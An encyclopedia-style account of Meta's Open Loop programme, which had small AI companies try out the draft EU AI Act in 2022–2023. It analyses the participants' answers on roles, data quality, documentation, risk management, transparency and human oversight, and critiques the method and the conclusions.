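# Open Loop's test of the draft EU AI Act, 2022–2023

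## The draft AI Act and how Open Loop tested it

Open Loop is a program of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that tests laws and guidance with the technology companies that would have to follow them. In June and July 2022 it showed parts of the European Union's draft AI Act to 53 mostly small organisations, nearly all of them AI companies, and asked whether they understood the text and could comply with it. The program produced five reports between November 2022 and June 2023 with advice for the lawmakers who were still amending the draft. The EU adopted the final AI Act in 2024.

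### The draft of April 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes common rules for developing, selling and using AI systems, some outright prohibitions, and conformity assessments that the Commission adapted from product safety law. Makers of lifts and toys have to show that their products meet certain requirements before they go on sale, and the Commission wanted the makers of some AI systems to do the same. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal's aims included safety, respect for fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors and a single market without diverging national rules.

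A company's obligations under the draft Act depended on the risk posed by its AI system. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems were those in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or law enforcement, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices. A company could sell a high-risk system only if the system met requirements that Out-Law News' *Risk-based regulation of AI proposed by EU policy makers* sums up as data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company also had to run a risk management process and draw up technical documentation, with the contents listed in Annex IV of the draft, to show that the system met the requirements. Chatbots were subject only to a light transparency duty. The rules did not cover systems such as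 spam filters, the example given in eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Most of these duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The draft's other main role was the user (called the "deployer" in the final Act), an organisation or professional using the system under its own authority. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a user, but the draft's definitions gave its patients no role.

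Open Loop tested the Act while lawmakers were still rewriting it. Since November 2021, the member states' governments had been working from a compromise version, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Members of the Parliament had tabled so many amendments that one on Article 53, dated June 2022, is numbered 2,333. In September, Gregory Allen still described the Act as in negotiation when he hosted *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Open Loop stuck to the Commission's original wording, except in one task that also asked about the Parliament's proposed changes on data quality.

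### Policy prototyping and the first European trial

Policy prototyping means trying out a rule on the people who would have to follow it before it becomes law. The idea comes from product design, where a rough model exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, and it is older than Open Loop. Buchanan (2018), a British government adviser, reported in *Prototyping for policy* on a Stanford conference where lawyers, officials, technologists and designers discussed it. Kimbell and Bailey (2017), who had observed teams inside government, warned in *Prototyping and the new spirit of policymaking* that it was bringing market thinking further into the state and could reinforce existing power. They were writing about governments' own experiments, and the concern is stronger when a large company runs the experiment on a law that will bind it.

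Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that year, launched Open Loop on 11 January 2021. Meta's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021) describes a four-step cycle. A consortium drafts a prototype of a rule, companies apply it to their own products under real conditions, the consortium revises it based on what they report, and policymakers receive recommendations.

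A first European trial had already followed this pattern. Between September and November 2020, ten AI companies applied a model law requiring risk assessments, and a playbook for carrying them out, to their own AI projects. They did this in a four-week design sprint, according to Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*. Andrade and Kontschieder published the results in *AI Impact Assessment* (2021) on the day of the launch. According to Meta, the trial helped the companies find and reduce risks they might otherwise not have addressed. Meta therefore argued that regulation should guide how companies assess risk and leave the specific measures open. At least three of the ten companies, Evo, Irida Labs and NAIX, returned for the AI Act program.

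### Partners, observers and reports

Meta designed and ran the AI Act program with the governments of Estonia and Malta. The participating bodies were Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, its Ministry of Justice, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public regulator. Two consulting firms, Considerati and Hyve Innovate, supported the work. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022), is the main record of the program. Andrade and Zarra both worked on AI policy at Meta.

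Andrade and Zarra also thank many partners and observers, including two members of the European Parliament, Eva Maydell and Ivan Štefanec; officials from the OECD and Britain's data protection authority; a dozen academics and think-tank researchers; and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through the Parliament, gave the opening keynote at a kickoff event with more than 80 attendees. Observing the program or speaking at its opening does not imply endorsement of its findings, and Andrade and Zarra do not attribute the recommendations to the observers.

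The program had three parts. One covered the requirements for AI systems, and another covered regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The third examined how the draft divided roles between providers, users and others. *Bridging the gap between tech and policy innovation in Europe* (2022), by the Danish participant 2021.AI, mentions questionnaires, workshops, online forums, testing sessions and "policy jams" as formats in which companies took part.

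Open Loop's web page for the program, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the dates of the five reports, but one entry for June 2023 mistakenly repeats the description of the first report. The actual subject of the report in that entry is clear from *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes* (Fuelle, 2023), an account by an employee of Credo AI, a company that took part in the program.

| Published | Part of the program | Subject |
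|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Requirements | Results of the Open Loop Forum |
| April 2023 | Roles | An alternative to the draft's list of actors |
| April 2023 | Sandboxes | Goals of sandboxes under Article 53 and conditions for their success |
| June 2023 | Requirements | A "deep dive" on risk management and transparency |
| June 2023 | Requirements | When and how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |

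### Inside the Forum

The Open Loop Forum, the source of the first report, was a closed online platform that ran for three weeks in June and July 2022. Most participants joined by personal invitation, but Meta's team also accepted companies that applied through the Open Loop website or social media. Companies had to be active in the EU market and develop AI products that could fall under the Act. The team also aimed for a balance between European regions.

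On the platform, participants worked through five activities covering the definitions of the actors (Article 3), risk management (Article 9), data quality (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), and transparency together with human oversight (Articles 13 and 14). A "bonus activity" on sandboxes (Article 53) was open to anyone interested. For each activity, Andrade and Zarra first guessed what the legislator wanted to achieve, then looked at whether the article would achieve it. They assumed, for example, that the data rules were meant to make systems accurate and robust, and that the documentation rules were meant to produce a file from which an outsider could judge whether a system conforms.

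The first activity illustrates the format. Participants read the draft's definitions of provider, user, importer and distributor and ticked the roles that applied to them. They then said how far they agreed that the line between user and provider is always clear, and whether they could describe the "intended purpose" of their own system as the draft defines it. Finally, they read a short scenario in which a company called ABC puts a machine learning model on the market and a hospital uses it, and they said who was the provider, who was the user, and why. Moderators asked participants to clarify their open answers, and participants could discuss the questions among themselves. These exchanges make the answers richer but less independent, since a participant who has just read a colleague's view may simply agree with it.

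In all, 62 people from 53 organisations produced 2,966 posts, or about 48 per person. The total counts every answer to a multiple-choice question as a post, so it overstates how much participants debated. Not everyone answered every question: 49 responded to the one about their role and 48 to the next two.

### Who took part

The sample was mostly small firms. Of the 53, 16 were micro enterprises with fewer than ten employees, 26 were small, with fewer than 49, seven were medium-sized, and four were large, with more than 250. Most had been in business for under five years. The respondents were mainly technical staff, and many were also chief executives or chief technology officers, as happens in companies of this size. About half had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation.

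The participants included Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology; Translated, an Italian language services company; and Irida Labs, a Greek computer vision firm. Others worked on chatbots, medical devices, recruitment or the analysis of emotions. There were also two law firms, Travers Smith and TGS Baltic, and a university, Vytautas Magnus in Lithuania. The acknowledgements name 54 organisations, one more than the official count, and give no EU country for eleven of them. Most of the eleven are British, but Credo AI and WingDriver are American and Armilla AI is Canadian. The group was therefore more mixed than *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) suggests when it refers to "more than 50 European AI companies".

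Five participants, including Credo AI and 2021.AI, sold AI governance tools, which are software and services that help other companies control their AI and comply with rules. A demanding law enlarges their market, so their interest in the draft differed from that of a start-up that would have to pay for compliance. The Forum's totals combine both kinds of company.

Meta offered participants guest talks and question-and-answer sessions with its AI Research team and the team behind PyTorch, its widely used machine learning software. It also featured participants on Open Loop's website and gave advertising credits on its platforms to selected companies that went on to the second phase. These benefits seem unlikely to have swayed opinions on data quality. Recruitment by invitation probably distorted the results more, because companies already on good terms with Meta or interested in regulation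 were easier to find and more likely to accept.

### What the method could measure

The Forum recorded what companies said they could do. When a participant said it could assess the risks of its system, nobody inspected the assessment. Andrade and Zarra say in an endnote that they did not check whether each participant had assigned itself the right role under the draft, and they concede that companies may over- or underestimate their ability to comply. In the 2020 trial, by contrast, the companies had carried out a complete procedure on their own projects. Open Loop's *How we work* describes the same ideal, with a playbook, a test framework and attention to the costs of complying, but the Forum was closer to a structured consultation.

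Open Loop's test was useful for showing whether the draft AI Act was clear. If the chief technology officer of an AI company cannot tell what an article requires, that is direct evidence, without an audit, that the article is unclear. Several participants had not read the draft before they joined, so their answers also show how the text reads to a newcomer. The test gave weaker evidence of whether companies could comply. In the summer of 2022 no company had yet had to change anything, so participants who said "yes, we could do this" were making a forecast. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that regulators learn from the changes companies make to their design and testing once a law puts pressure on them, and that no one can remove all legal uncertainty in advance.

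Open Loop recruited only organisations that the law was likely to bind. Most of them were providers, and only one respondent described itself solely as a user. Hospitals, employers and police forces that buy AI systems were missing, and so were the patients, job applicants and suspects on whom such systems are used. In its description of the method, Open Loop gives civil society organisations the task of speaking for the people a technology affects. Such organisations were among the program's partners and observers, but they did not answer the Forum's questions. A company can say whether it is able to write instructions for a nurse, but it can only guess whether the nurse could act on them or whether the patient would be any safer.

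Andrade and Zarra acknowledge part of this in the first report, where they say that a panel made up only of AI companies may give biased answers and cite a 2021 paper, "Exploring Policy Prototyping", by Gils, Vranckaert and Benichou. Thomas Gils's work at KU Leuven University included running policy prototyping projects for a Belgian research centre, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Thomas Gils*. Andrade and Zarra add that their findings may not hold for medium and large companies. The sample included only four large firms, and Meta itself did not take part, so the Forum has almost no evidence of how the biggest developers would have coped with the draft.

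## Testing the rules on responsibility, data and documentation

A company's duties under the draft AI Act depended on its role, so the Forum began with the definitions in Article 3. The roles participants could choose included provider, user, importer and distributor. An importer brings onto the EU market a system that bears the name of someone established outside the EU. A distributor passes a system on without changing its properties.

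### Providers and users

Of 49 respondents, 23 called themselves providers only, and nine called themselves both provider and user. Most of the others chose other combinations. Andrade and Zarra take this as a sign that the definitions are clear, but the answers don't show whether respondents chose correctly. LearnerShape, a British company, thought it was a user because it built on AI models that others had developed. TAWNY, a German company, used AI systems while developing its own products.

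Of 48 respondents, 45% disagreed with the statement that the line between user and provider is always clear. One counterexample is enough to reject a statement with "always" in it, so it is a little surprising that more than half did not disagree. A firm can also hold both roles without the line being unclear. If it sells a chatbot and screens job applicants with software it bought, it is the provider of the first system and the user of the second. Fuelle gives the example of a company that develops a system for its own use, such as predicting credit risk or detecting fraud. The draft covers that case too, because anyone who puts a system into service under their own name is a provider. The company therefore has both sets of duties.

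The definitions work less well when two organisations shape the same system. In the hospital scenario, most participants said that ABC, which sells the model, was the provider and the hospital the user, though several added conditions. YData Labs assumed that the hospital would not supply new data to train or update the model. SynerScope thought the distinction would become less clear if the hospital entered data outside the model's intended use or built the model into its own system.

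Article 28 of the draft answered some of these doubts. It gave the provider's duties to any user that changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it. The Forum's activity on roles presented only the definitions in Article 3, so it probably made the draft look less complete than it was. But Article 28 dealt with changes to a finished product, so it did not help with a hospital that supplies the training data or sets the requirements while ABC is still building the model. Andrade and Zarra call this "co-production" and suggest that the law should define when the two parties become "co-providers". They suspect that the draft borrowed its split between provider and user from product liability, where it fits better because someone who buys a toaster, for example, has not helped to make it.

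They also point out that the definitions leave out the doctor or nurse who operates the system, since the "user" is the hospital. Deeploy, a Dutch participant, observed that from the patient's point of view the hospital is the provider.

The last question on definitions concerned the "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Of 48 respondents, 77% agreed that they could describe the intended purpose of their own system, and Andrade and Zarra conclude that there is "little doubt" that providers could meet this requirement. That conclusion is premature, because in a later activity some respondents said that they would struggle to state how accurate their system was because it served many different uses. A company in that position can write down an intended purpose, but it may be too broad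 for a hospital or an employer to learn much from it.

### Who is liable for a biased hiring model

A second scenario involved more parties. Aladin, a multinational e-commerce company, hires a consulting firm, Baloo, to build a model that selects the best candidates for jobs. Baloo trains the model with Pocahontas, an open-source machine learning framework from Goofy, a "social technology company". The training data comes from Simba, a data-based marketing company. The finished model is biased against women, most likely because the training data is unrepresentative. Participants had to say who was liable.

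Participants most often held Aladin responsible, because it had commissioned the model and used it on applicants. Irida Labs argued that the user is always liable for harm to the people affected. AUNOA, a Spanish company, objected that Aladin could not be expected to know everything about the models and data behind technology it had bought. Participants named Baloo next most often, saying that it should have checked the data and tested the model's predictions before delivery, though some saw the poor data as a mitigating circumstance. Some also blamed Simba, which had prepared the data for profit. Few blamed Goofy, but Enzai Technologies asked whether it should escape blame if it knew of a dangerous flaw in the framework and had warned nobody.

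Andrade and Zarra give no counts for these answers, so "most often" could mean a large majority or a narrow lead. They call Aladin the user and Baloo the provider, but Aladin may count as a provider under the draft, whose definition includes anyone who "has an AI system developed" in order to put it into service under its own name. According to an endnote, participants referred to Aladin both as a user and as a provider. This is better evidence of a problem with the roles than the poll about what is "always" clear, because here participants applied the definitions to a concrete, ordinary case and reached different answers.

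The draft set out how companies must build and use AI systems but left compensation for harm largely to other laws, as several participants noticed. TAWNY expected contracts between the companies to settle most questions of liability, as in car manufacturing, and the law firm Travers Smith asked whether a regulator should overrule such a contract at all, provided that liability "sits somewhere". A rejected applicant signed none of these contracts, so they can decide whether Aladin recovers its losses from Baloo but not whether she gets compensation. Palko, a Portuguese company, proposed that all the companies follow the voluntary codes of conduct in Title IX of the draft, but those codes were for systems that were not high-risk, and recruitment was on the high-risk list.

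Zupervise's division of the work is closer to what a regulation can do. Simba should have assessed its data and added more representative data on women, Baloo should have tested whether the model treated groups differently, and Aladin should have paid for regular independent audits. Goofy should publish information about the framework's limitations. Fuelle adds an incentive by proposing that decisions on liability take into account whether anyone asked for proof that the system, model or data was fair. Aladin could not then plead ignorance if it had never asked.

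Goofy resembles Meta, which is also a social media company that provides an open-source framework for training models, PyTorch. Andrade and Zarra do not mention the resemblance, so this is an inference, and nothing suggests that it changed anyone's answer. But the scenario favoured Goofy by tracing the bias to Simba's data. A framework is a set of tools for training a model and does not affect how representative a data set is, so participants had good reason not to hold its maker responsible. Their answers do not apply to a company that gives away a trained model, because the flaw may be in the model itself.

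Like the Forum, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2022) found the roles unclear. It considered the identity and duties of the provider ambiguous in several common business models, and it recommended an explicit exemption for placing AI systems online as free and open-source software. Open Loop's program page describes the alternative roles in its April 2023 report as "a more accurate representation of the AI ecosystem". CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), published after the final AI Act was adopted, still treats the division of responsibility between companies as a key issue.

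### Data "free of errors" and "complete"

Article 10 of the draft would have covered Simba's unrepresentative data. It required the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and to have "appropriate statistical properties". Fifty-three participants rated how feasible each requirement was, more than answered any other question in the first report. They considered "relevant" and "representative" the most feasible, disagreed about the statistical properties, and clearly rejected "free of errors" and "complete".

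Evo commented that nobody will ever find a data set that is error-free and complete, and LearnerShape expected the rule to slow AI development in Europe. Wayve, the developer of self-driving technology, objected that whether data is complete or representative depends on where the system will be used. A system trained on a "complete, representative" data set therefore stops being fit for purpose when somebody moves it to a new context. For a self-driving car, that could mean a city with different road signs. The objection applies to both requirements, although respondents had found the "representative" one feasible.

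Participants were confident that their data was relevant and representative, but they also said that these qualities are subjective and very hard to measure. These requirements may have seemed feasible because they were vague. A company can nearly always argue that its data is relevant, whereas a single wrong label shows that a dataset is not "free of errors". Andrade and Zarra first record less consensus about statistical properties but later report "a high degree of confidence" about them as well, which blurs the results somewhat.

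They conclude that, as absolute requirements, the two rejected terms would make it impossible in practice to provide high-risk AI systems in Europe. A literal reading of Article 10 supports this. Under Recital 44, part of the draft's explanatory preamble, data had only to be "sufficiently" free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. A court would probably have taken the recital into account, but a recital cannot override an article, and a small company deciding whether to enter the market would reasonably plan for the stricter reading. The companies' objection is therefore a valid criticism of the drafting, even if the outcome they predicted was unlikely.

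Participants also saw wording that the European Parliament was working on. It required data sets to be up to date and, "to the best extent possible" given the state of the art, free of errors and as complete as possible. This replaced the absolute standard with a new one that companies would have to interpret. Some respondents found it slightly better and more forward-looking, while others found it ambiguous and hard to measure. TGS Baltic, a law firm, warned that such criteria are easy for a company to manipulate and even easier for an opponent to use against the company. The firm wanted the law to state when a data set could meet a less rigid standard and which parameters to use in judging each quality.

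The division among respondents gradually disappears from the published accounts. In the detailed results, respondents are split on the Parliament's text as a whole, though they accept that "as possible" eases the burden of the two rejected terms, "free of errors" and "complete". In the observations that follow, the new wording "is seen as an improvement but still falls short of the mark". The executive summary mentions only the improvement. In a March 2023 article for Meta, Andrade and Zarra wrote that participants "encourage" a "best effort" approach. The summary is defensible if it refers only to the two rejected terms, but a lawmaker who read nothing else would not have learned that some companies considered the Parliament's solution unworkable too.

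### Technical documentation

Participants read parts of Annex IV, which listed the contents of the technical documentation required by Article 11, and said how clear the items were and how confident they felt. Andrade and Zarra write that they tested whether participants could draw up this documentation, but nobody drew up a document. Only about 40 people answered, down from the 53 who had rated the data rules.

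The annex first required a general description of the system, including its purpose, its version, the hardware it runs on and its instructions for use. The 39 respondents to this part were mostly confident that they could supply it, though they feared it would take too much work. Two items were unclear to some participants. One required an explanation of how the system "interacts" with outside hardware or software, and a participant wondered whether opening a model in a web browser counts as an interaction. The other required photographs or illustrations of external features and "internal layout" where the AI system is a component of a product. Such pictures make sense for a lift or an X-ray machine. Translated, an experienced AI company whose system displays a score on a dashboard for project managers, called the item "completely obscure" and could not tell whether the dashboard made its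 system a component of a product. The annex required information only "as applicable", so Translated could probably have left the pictures out, but this was not clear to the company from the text.

The annex also required a detailed description of the methods and steps used to develop the system. The 40 respondents split evenly on whether they understood how much detail this meant. Gossik, a Swiss company, doubted that anyone could record all the assumptions behind a design, because developers make many of them without noticing. Respondents had the most difficulty with the "main classification choices", a phrase some did not understand. One pointed out that unsupervised models, which sort data into groups that no human has defined in advance, may form their categories only once they are in use. A provider could still describe how the model forms its groups, but the draft did not specify whether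 that would be enough.

Another item covered the system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Most of the 39 respondents found this at least somewhat clear, and most thought it feasible, but they asked how finely to divide people into groups. TGS Baltic doubted that accuracy was the right measure. The VR Hive, a British company, said it might learn a model's limitations only late in testing, when end users try out a prototype. Even so, if Baloo had needed to report the hiring model's accuracy for women and men separately, it would have had a good chance of finding the bias before Aladin rejected anybody.

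Pre-trained models raised the hardest problem. The draft required information about training methods and training data "where relevant", and participants thought it was almost always relevant. Credo AI added that this information matters even more once someone finds a model making biased predictions, because many such faults originate in the data. Yet a company that builds on another firm's model usually does not have this information. The VR Hive could not tell who should document a product that combines several in-house and outside models, or whether each model needed a separate file. Andrade and Zarra connect this to the gap in Article 3. The maker of a general model had no high-risk duties, even if a customer built the model into a system for the police, and the customer then had to document a model it could not inspect.

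Lawmakers later addressed part of this problem. According to CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), the final AI Act requires suppliers of inputs to high-risk systems to agree in writing how they will share information and give assistance. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless the input is a general-purpose AI model, so a framework like Goofy's would be exempt. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) still reports difficulties in getting compliance information for high-risk systems, particularly when they use open-source models.

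### Do detailed rules create a need for guidance?

Andrade and Zarra draw their own tentative conclusion from these answers about how to write laws. Each item in a long list of specific requirements raises new questions, they argue, even though the list appears to give companies certainty. The law then needs detailed guidance to answer those questions, and companies lose the flexibility to comply in their own way. A more abstract law would leave the details to regulators, market standards and the courts.

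The Forum's evidence for it is weak. Article 10 described good data in a few general terms, making it about as different from the detailed Annex IV as any part of the draft, yet the companies asked for guidance and metrics there too. Their trouble with the annex came largely from vague words such as "interacts" and "accuracy", and from an item written with physical products in mind. Better drafting would have fixed both without shortening the annex. The companies asked for more specific instructions, in the form of templates, metrics and a stated level of detail.

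It is consistent to want both a short law and detailed guidance, because a regulator can revise a template faster than a parliament can amend an annex, and a company with an unusual product could depart from a template that is not binding. This is probably the best case for the argument, and Open Loop could have tested it by giving some participants Annex IV and others a one-paragraph duty with a template, then comparing the files they produced. Open Loop's conclusion matches the position Meta had already taken after the 2020 trial, when it argued that regulation should leave specific measures open. The March 2023 article goes further and says that the participants themselves "warned against setting out too-detailed rules". In the first report, the participants complain about the workload and how detailed the items are, but it is the writers who argue against prescriptive law.

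The workload complaint does not depend on whether the annex was clear. Some participants asked why they should produce files that regulators lacked the staff to read. Andrade and Zarra warn that the requirement could become a "paper tiger" and that a small company might reduce risk more by spending its limited compliance budget elsewhere. That may be true, but the first report gives no estimate of hours or costs to support it. A file can be useful even if no regulator reads it in advance. If a rejected applicant complains about Aladin's hiring model, an investigator will want to know what data Baloo used and how it tested the result, which is much easier to record during development than to reconstruct afterwards.

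## Testing the rules on risk, transparency and human oversight

Article 9 of the draft also required every provider of a high-risk AI system to run and document a risk management process, and to repeat it throughout the system's life. The provider first had to identify the "known and foreseeable" risks, then estimate the risks from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". After the launch, it had to look for further risks in the data it collected about the system in use. Finally, it had to take suitable measures against the risks it had found.

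The draft defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a hiring model, for example, should expect a busy recruiter to reject everyone with a low score without reading the applications, even if the instructions forbid it. The provider does not have to anticipate every possible use of the model. The extract from Article 9 that Andrade and Zarra reproduce for this activity contains the term but not the definition, so participants may have relied on the term's everyday meaning.

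### Willingness and ability to assess risk

Most of the 45 participants who responded disagreed with the statement that they would not perform a risk assessment if the Act did not class their system as high-risk. They pointed out that such a system can still carry some risk or interact with a high-risk one, and The VR Hive added that an assessment would reassure potential clients. Some participants would not do one without a legal duty. They argued that the law should require an assessment from everybody or from nobody, or that a system posing no risk to people should not need one. But a company can hardly know that its system poses no risk without assessing it in some way.

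Participants' answers show that they were willing to assess the risks of systems that are not high-risk. Andrade and Zarra conclude that they would do so, but the answers don't establish that. Most of the companies had no dedicated risk management system for AI or were still developing one, though some had a system for data protection. The statement participants responded to also did not define a risk assessment, so one company may have had an afternoon's discussion in mind and another the full process in Article 9. One participant doubted that voluntary assessments would be formal and structured, or that companies would spend much on them.

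Most of the 45 also said they understood the phrase "known and foreseeable risks", though a substantial number had little or no understanding of it. Those who understood it gave examples such as biased data, discrimination by gender or race, wrong decisions, poor performance, and failure to detect unwanted model behaviour. Andrade and Zarra observe that participants concentrated more on the causes of risk than on its impact. Biased data is a fault in a product that can lead to harm, such as a qualified woman not getting an interview or a patient getting the wrong diagnosis. A company that identifies only the biased data cannot tell how serious the risk is, because that depends on how likely the harm is and how badly it affects people.

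This observation is useful, but Andrade and Zarra slightly overstate it. Their executive summary lists discrimination among the impacts that participants paid less attention to, yet participants did give it as an example of a risk. The question also asked only for examples of risks, and developers may reasonably answer with faults they can fix.

Credo AI asked to whom a risk had to be known and foreseeable, since a regulator, a data scientist and an expert with a background in sociology would understand AI risk differently. Others wondered whether an overview of risk categories existed. Fuelle later repeated Credo AI's call for more specific guidelines and argued that companies should always assess AI systems for every dimension of risk, because bias can be hidden. Credo AI sells tools for this work and would benefit from such a rule. Academic work was starting to provide some guidance. *Risk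 Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) discusses Article 9 partly to help providers comply with it.

Participants then rated how confident they were that they could "assess and foresee risks and misuse" of their systems. Most were somewhat confident, but many of their comments were more doubtful. LearnerShape had found in testing that user behaviour is difficult to predict. It also builds infrastructure for other companies' applications, so it cannot foresee many of the uses. Enzai Technologies proposed limiting the duty to what a reasonable person would have foreseen, a test from English law. Of the few participants who were confident, some trusted their own critical thinking and others would commission an independent assessment of the model's performance, although that would reveal little about what people will do with the model.

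Andrade and Zarra conclude that foreseeing all the risks of misuse "seems a bridge too far", but the draft covered only reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is close to what Enzai proposed. The Forum's question left out the word "reasonably", so some of the doubts may concern a stricter duty than the one in the draft. LearnerShape's difficulty remains, because a company that does not know what its customers are building has little basis for predicting how they will misuse it. Andrade and Zarra suggest that a clear description of the intended purpose would at least help decide, after harm has occurred, whether the provider could have foreseen it.

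### Face matching and criminal sentencing

Two scenarios made the task more concrete. In the first, Jupiter's algorithm matches faces to a vast database of images from the internet, including social media. Jupiter intended it only for law enforcement, but investors and clients later used the app privately, for example on dates and at parties. Most participants thought that Jupiter could have foreseen this, because data collected for one purpose can be used for another. They said that a risk assessment should cover such uses and that Jupiter could have restricted the algorithm to law enforcement agencies.

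Participants had an advantage over Jupiter, since the scenario told them what had gone wrong. The case was also easy because the people who misused the app were Jupiter's own investors and clients, whose access it could presumably have controlled. The company Translated described the harder task of predicting misuse. It did not know how to cover so many possibilities systematically. It would use its own judgement, collect information on misuse that others had observed, and consult other professionals, including competitors, but it still saw a high chance of concentrating on the less harmful or less frequent kinds of misuse. Article 9 partly allowed for this by requiring providers to keep evaluating risks after launch, which let them correct their first guesses but would not help people harmed in the meantime.

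In the second scenario, Pluto is developing a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The system is meant to save criminal courts throughout Europe time and money and to improve sentencing. Pluto's executives know that such systems can discriminate by race. Under Article 9, a provider could leave some risk in place if the risk was "judged acceptable" and the provider told the user about it. Participants had to explain how they would assess this remaining risk and how much they would accept.

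Most often they proposed rigorous testing in different contexts and on varied data, with a minimum performance score. Others proposed checking the data for bias, or not letting the system make the final decision. Another proposal was to train the system for several years and then compare its decisions with new court cases. That would show whether the system agrees with judges, but if the judges treat defendants of different races unequally, a system that agrees with them will too.

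Participants listed several conditions under which they would accept a small bias:

- the system performs better than humans;
- people can appeal against its assessment;
- a person who receives a wrong sentence can get restitution;
- the system warns of an error so that a human can intervene.

Some participants would accept a remaining risk only if courts used the system for tasks other than sentencing, such as managing their workload. Others could not imagine any acceptable risk in a sentencing decision made without a human.

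Pluto could not meet all of these conditions by itself, since appeals and restitution depend on the courts and the state. An error warning would also do little against bias. A system can flag uncertain predictions, but if it has learned to overestimate the risk for one racial group, it may get that group's cases wrong without flagging them. A system that makes fewer mistakes than human judges can still treat people unequally if most of its mistakes are about one group. Participants did think about people who receive wrong sentences once they had a concrete case to consider. Their earlier emphasis on causes may therefore have had as much to do with the abstract question as with a tendency to overlook those people.

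### Explaining a system to its users

Article 13 of the draft required providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Most of the 37 respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could make the output interpretable, but a substantial minority were unsure or very unsure. Respondents were more confident that they could make a system transparent enough for appropriate use. Andrade and Zarra attribute the difference to the fact that designing for appropriate use aims to let people work with the system effectively rather than to explain it.

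Complex models caused the most obvious difficulty. DLabs.AI had no clear idea how to convey what it knew about such models to end users in a way they could understand. Credo AI noted that a company can choose a more explainable method, but that it will work much less well for some applications. For example, a large neural network may be more accurate than a short, easy-to-follow list of rules, but nobody can easily trace how it reached a result. Fuelle adds that some explanations give people false confidence in a model even when its results are wrong. Explaining a system could therefore make users worse at spotting its mistakes. Participants also noted that there was no standard way to evaluate how transparent a system is.

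Users may also ignore the provider's instructions, as indigo.ai pointed out. Article 29 of the draft required users to follow them, and Andrade and Zarra expect that a user who did not would probably take over liability from the provider. This would reassure the provider but would not make the system safer for patients.

Some participants feared that explaining their AI would give away intellectual property. Kodex AI did not want to disclose exactly how its AI worked, in case the companies under assessment learned to game it. But Article 13 concerned information for the user, here normally the organisation making the assessment, so this worry would apply mainly if companies had to disclose the information more widely. Participants had read only the first paragraph of the article. A later paragraph listed what the instructions had to contain, such as the system's accuracy, its limitations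 and the measures for human oversight. A company can usually provide this information without revealing how its model works.

### The doctor and the risk manager

Article 14 required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively while they were in use. Most of the 36 participants who rated the technical skill they expected an overseer to need chose an average level or higher. In the discussion, however, participants commonly said that users should need little or no technical skill. Voxist warned that requiring users to understand a system's design would seriously limit sales. Credo AI thought that users of high-risk systems might need training, but compared it to a driving test, which does not cover how an engine works. Future Intelligence said the skill needed depended partly on the manual, which should show what a biased output may look like and warn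 users about their own biases in reading the results.

Andrade and Zarra reconcile these answers by distinguishing between operating a system and overseeing it. Their examples are a doctor, who uses the system every day, and an AI risk manager, who monitors its performance. Both may work for the same hospital, which the draft Act treated as a single user.

Suppose a hospital uses a system that marks possible tumours on X-rays. To decide whether to order a biopsy, the doctor needs to know why the system marked a particular spot on a patient's scan and when its marks are unreliable. The risk manager needs error rates for thousands of scans, broken down by sex and age, and needs to know whether they change after a software update. If the system misses more tumours in women, the doctor may not notice, because she sees one patient at a time. The risk manager can find that pattern but can't tell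 that the mark on one scan is only an old scar.

The distinction leaves open how much skill the doctor needs. Andrade and Zarra accept that both people have a part in oversight, and Article 14 called for overseers to be able to disregard the system's output in a particular case. Here, that decision is the doctor's. She needs medical knowledge and enough understanding of the system's weaknesses to disagree with it, but she does not need to know how to build a model. The Forum asked about "technical skills" in general, so the answers do not distinguish the skills she needs from those the risk manager needs.

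Andrade and Zarra also conclude from these answers that human oversight will require highly skilled workers, and that the EU has too few of them. The shortage may be real, but the expectations of 36 participants, nearly all from companies that develop AI, are weak evidence of what hospitals and courts will need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) shows that Article 13 of the final AI Act still focuses on enabling "deployers" to interpret a system's output. In this example the deployer is the hospital, so the article's main duty still does not distinguish between the doctor and the risk manager.

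### The two reports of June 2023

Open Loop returned to these subjects in two further reports. Only short summaries of the reports are readily available, and they omit the tasks, samples and detailed results.

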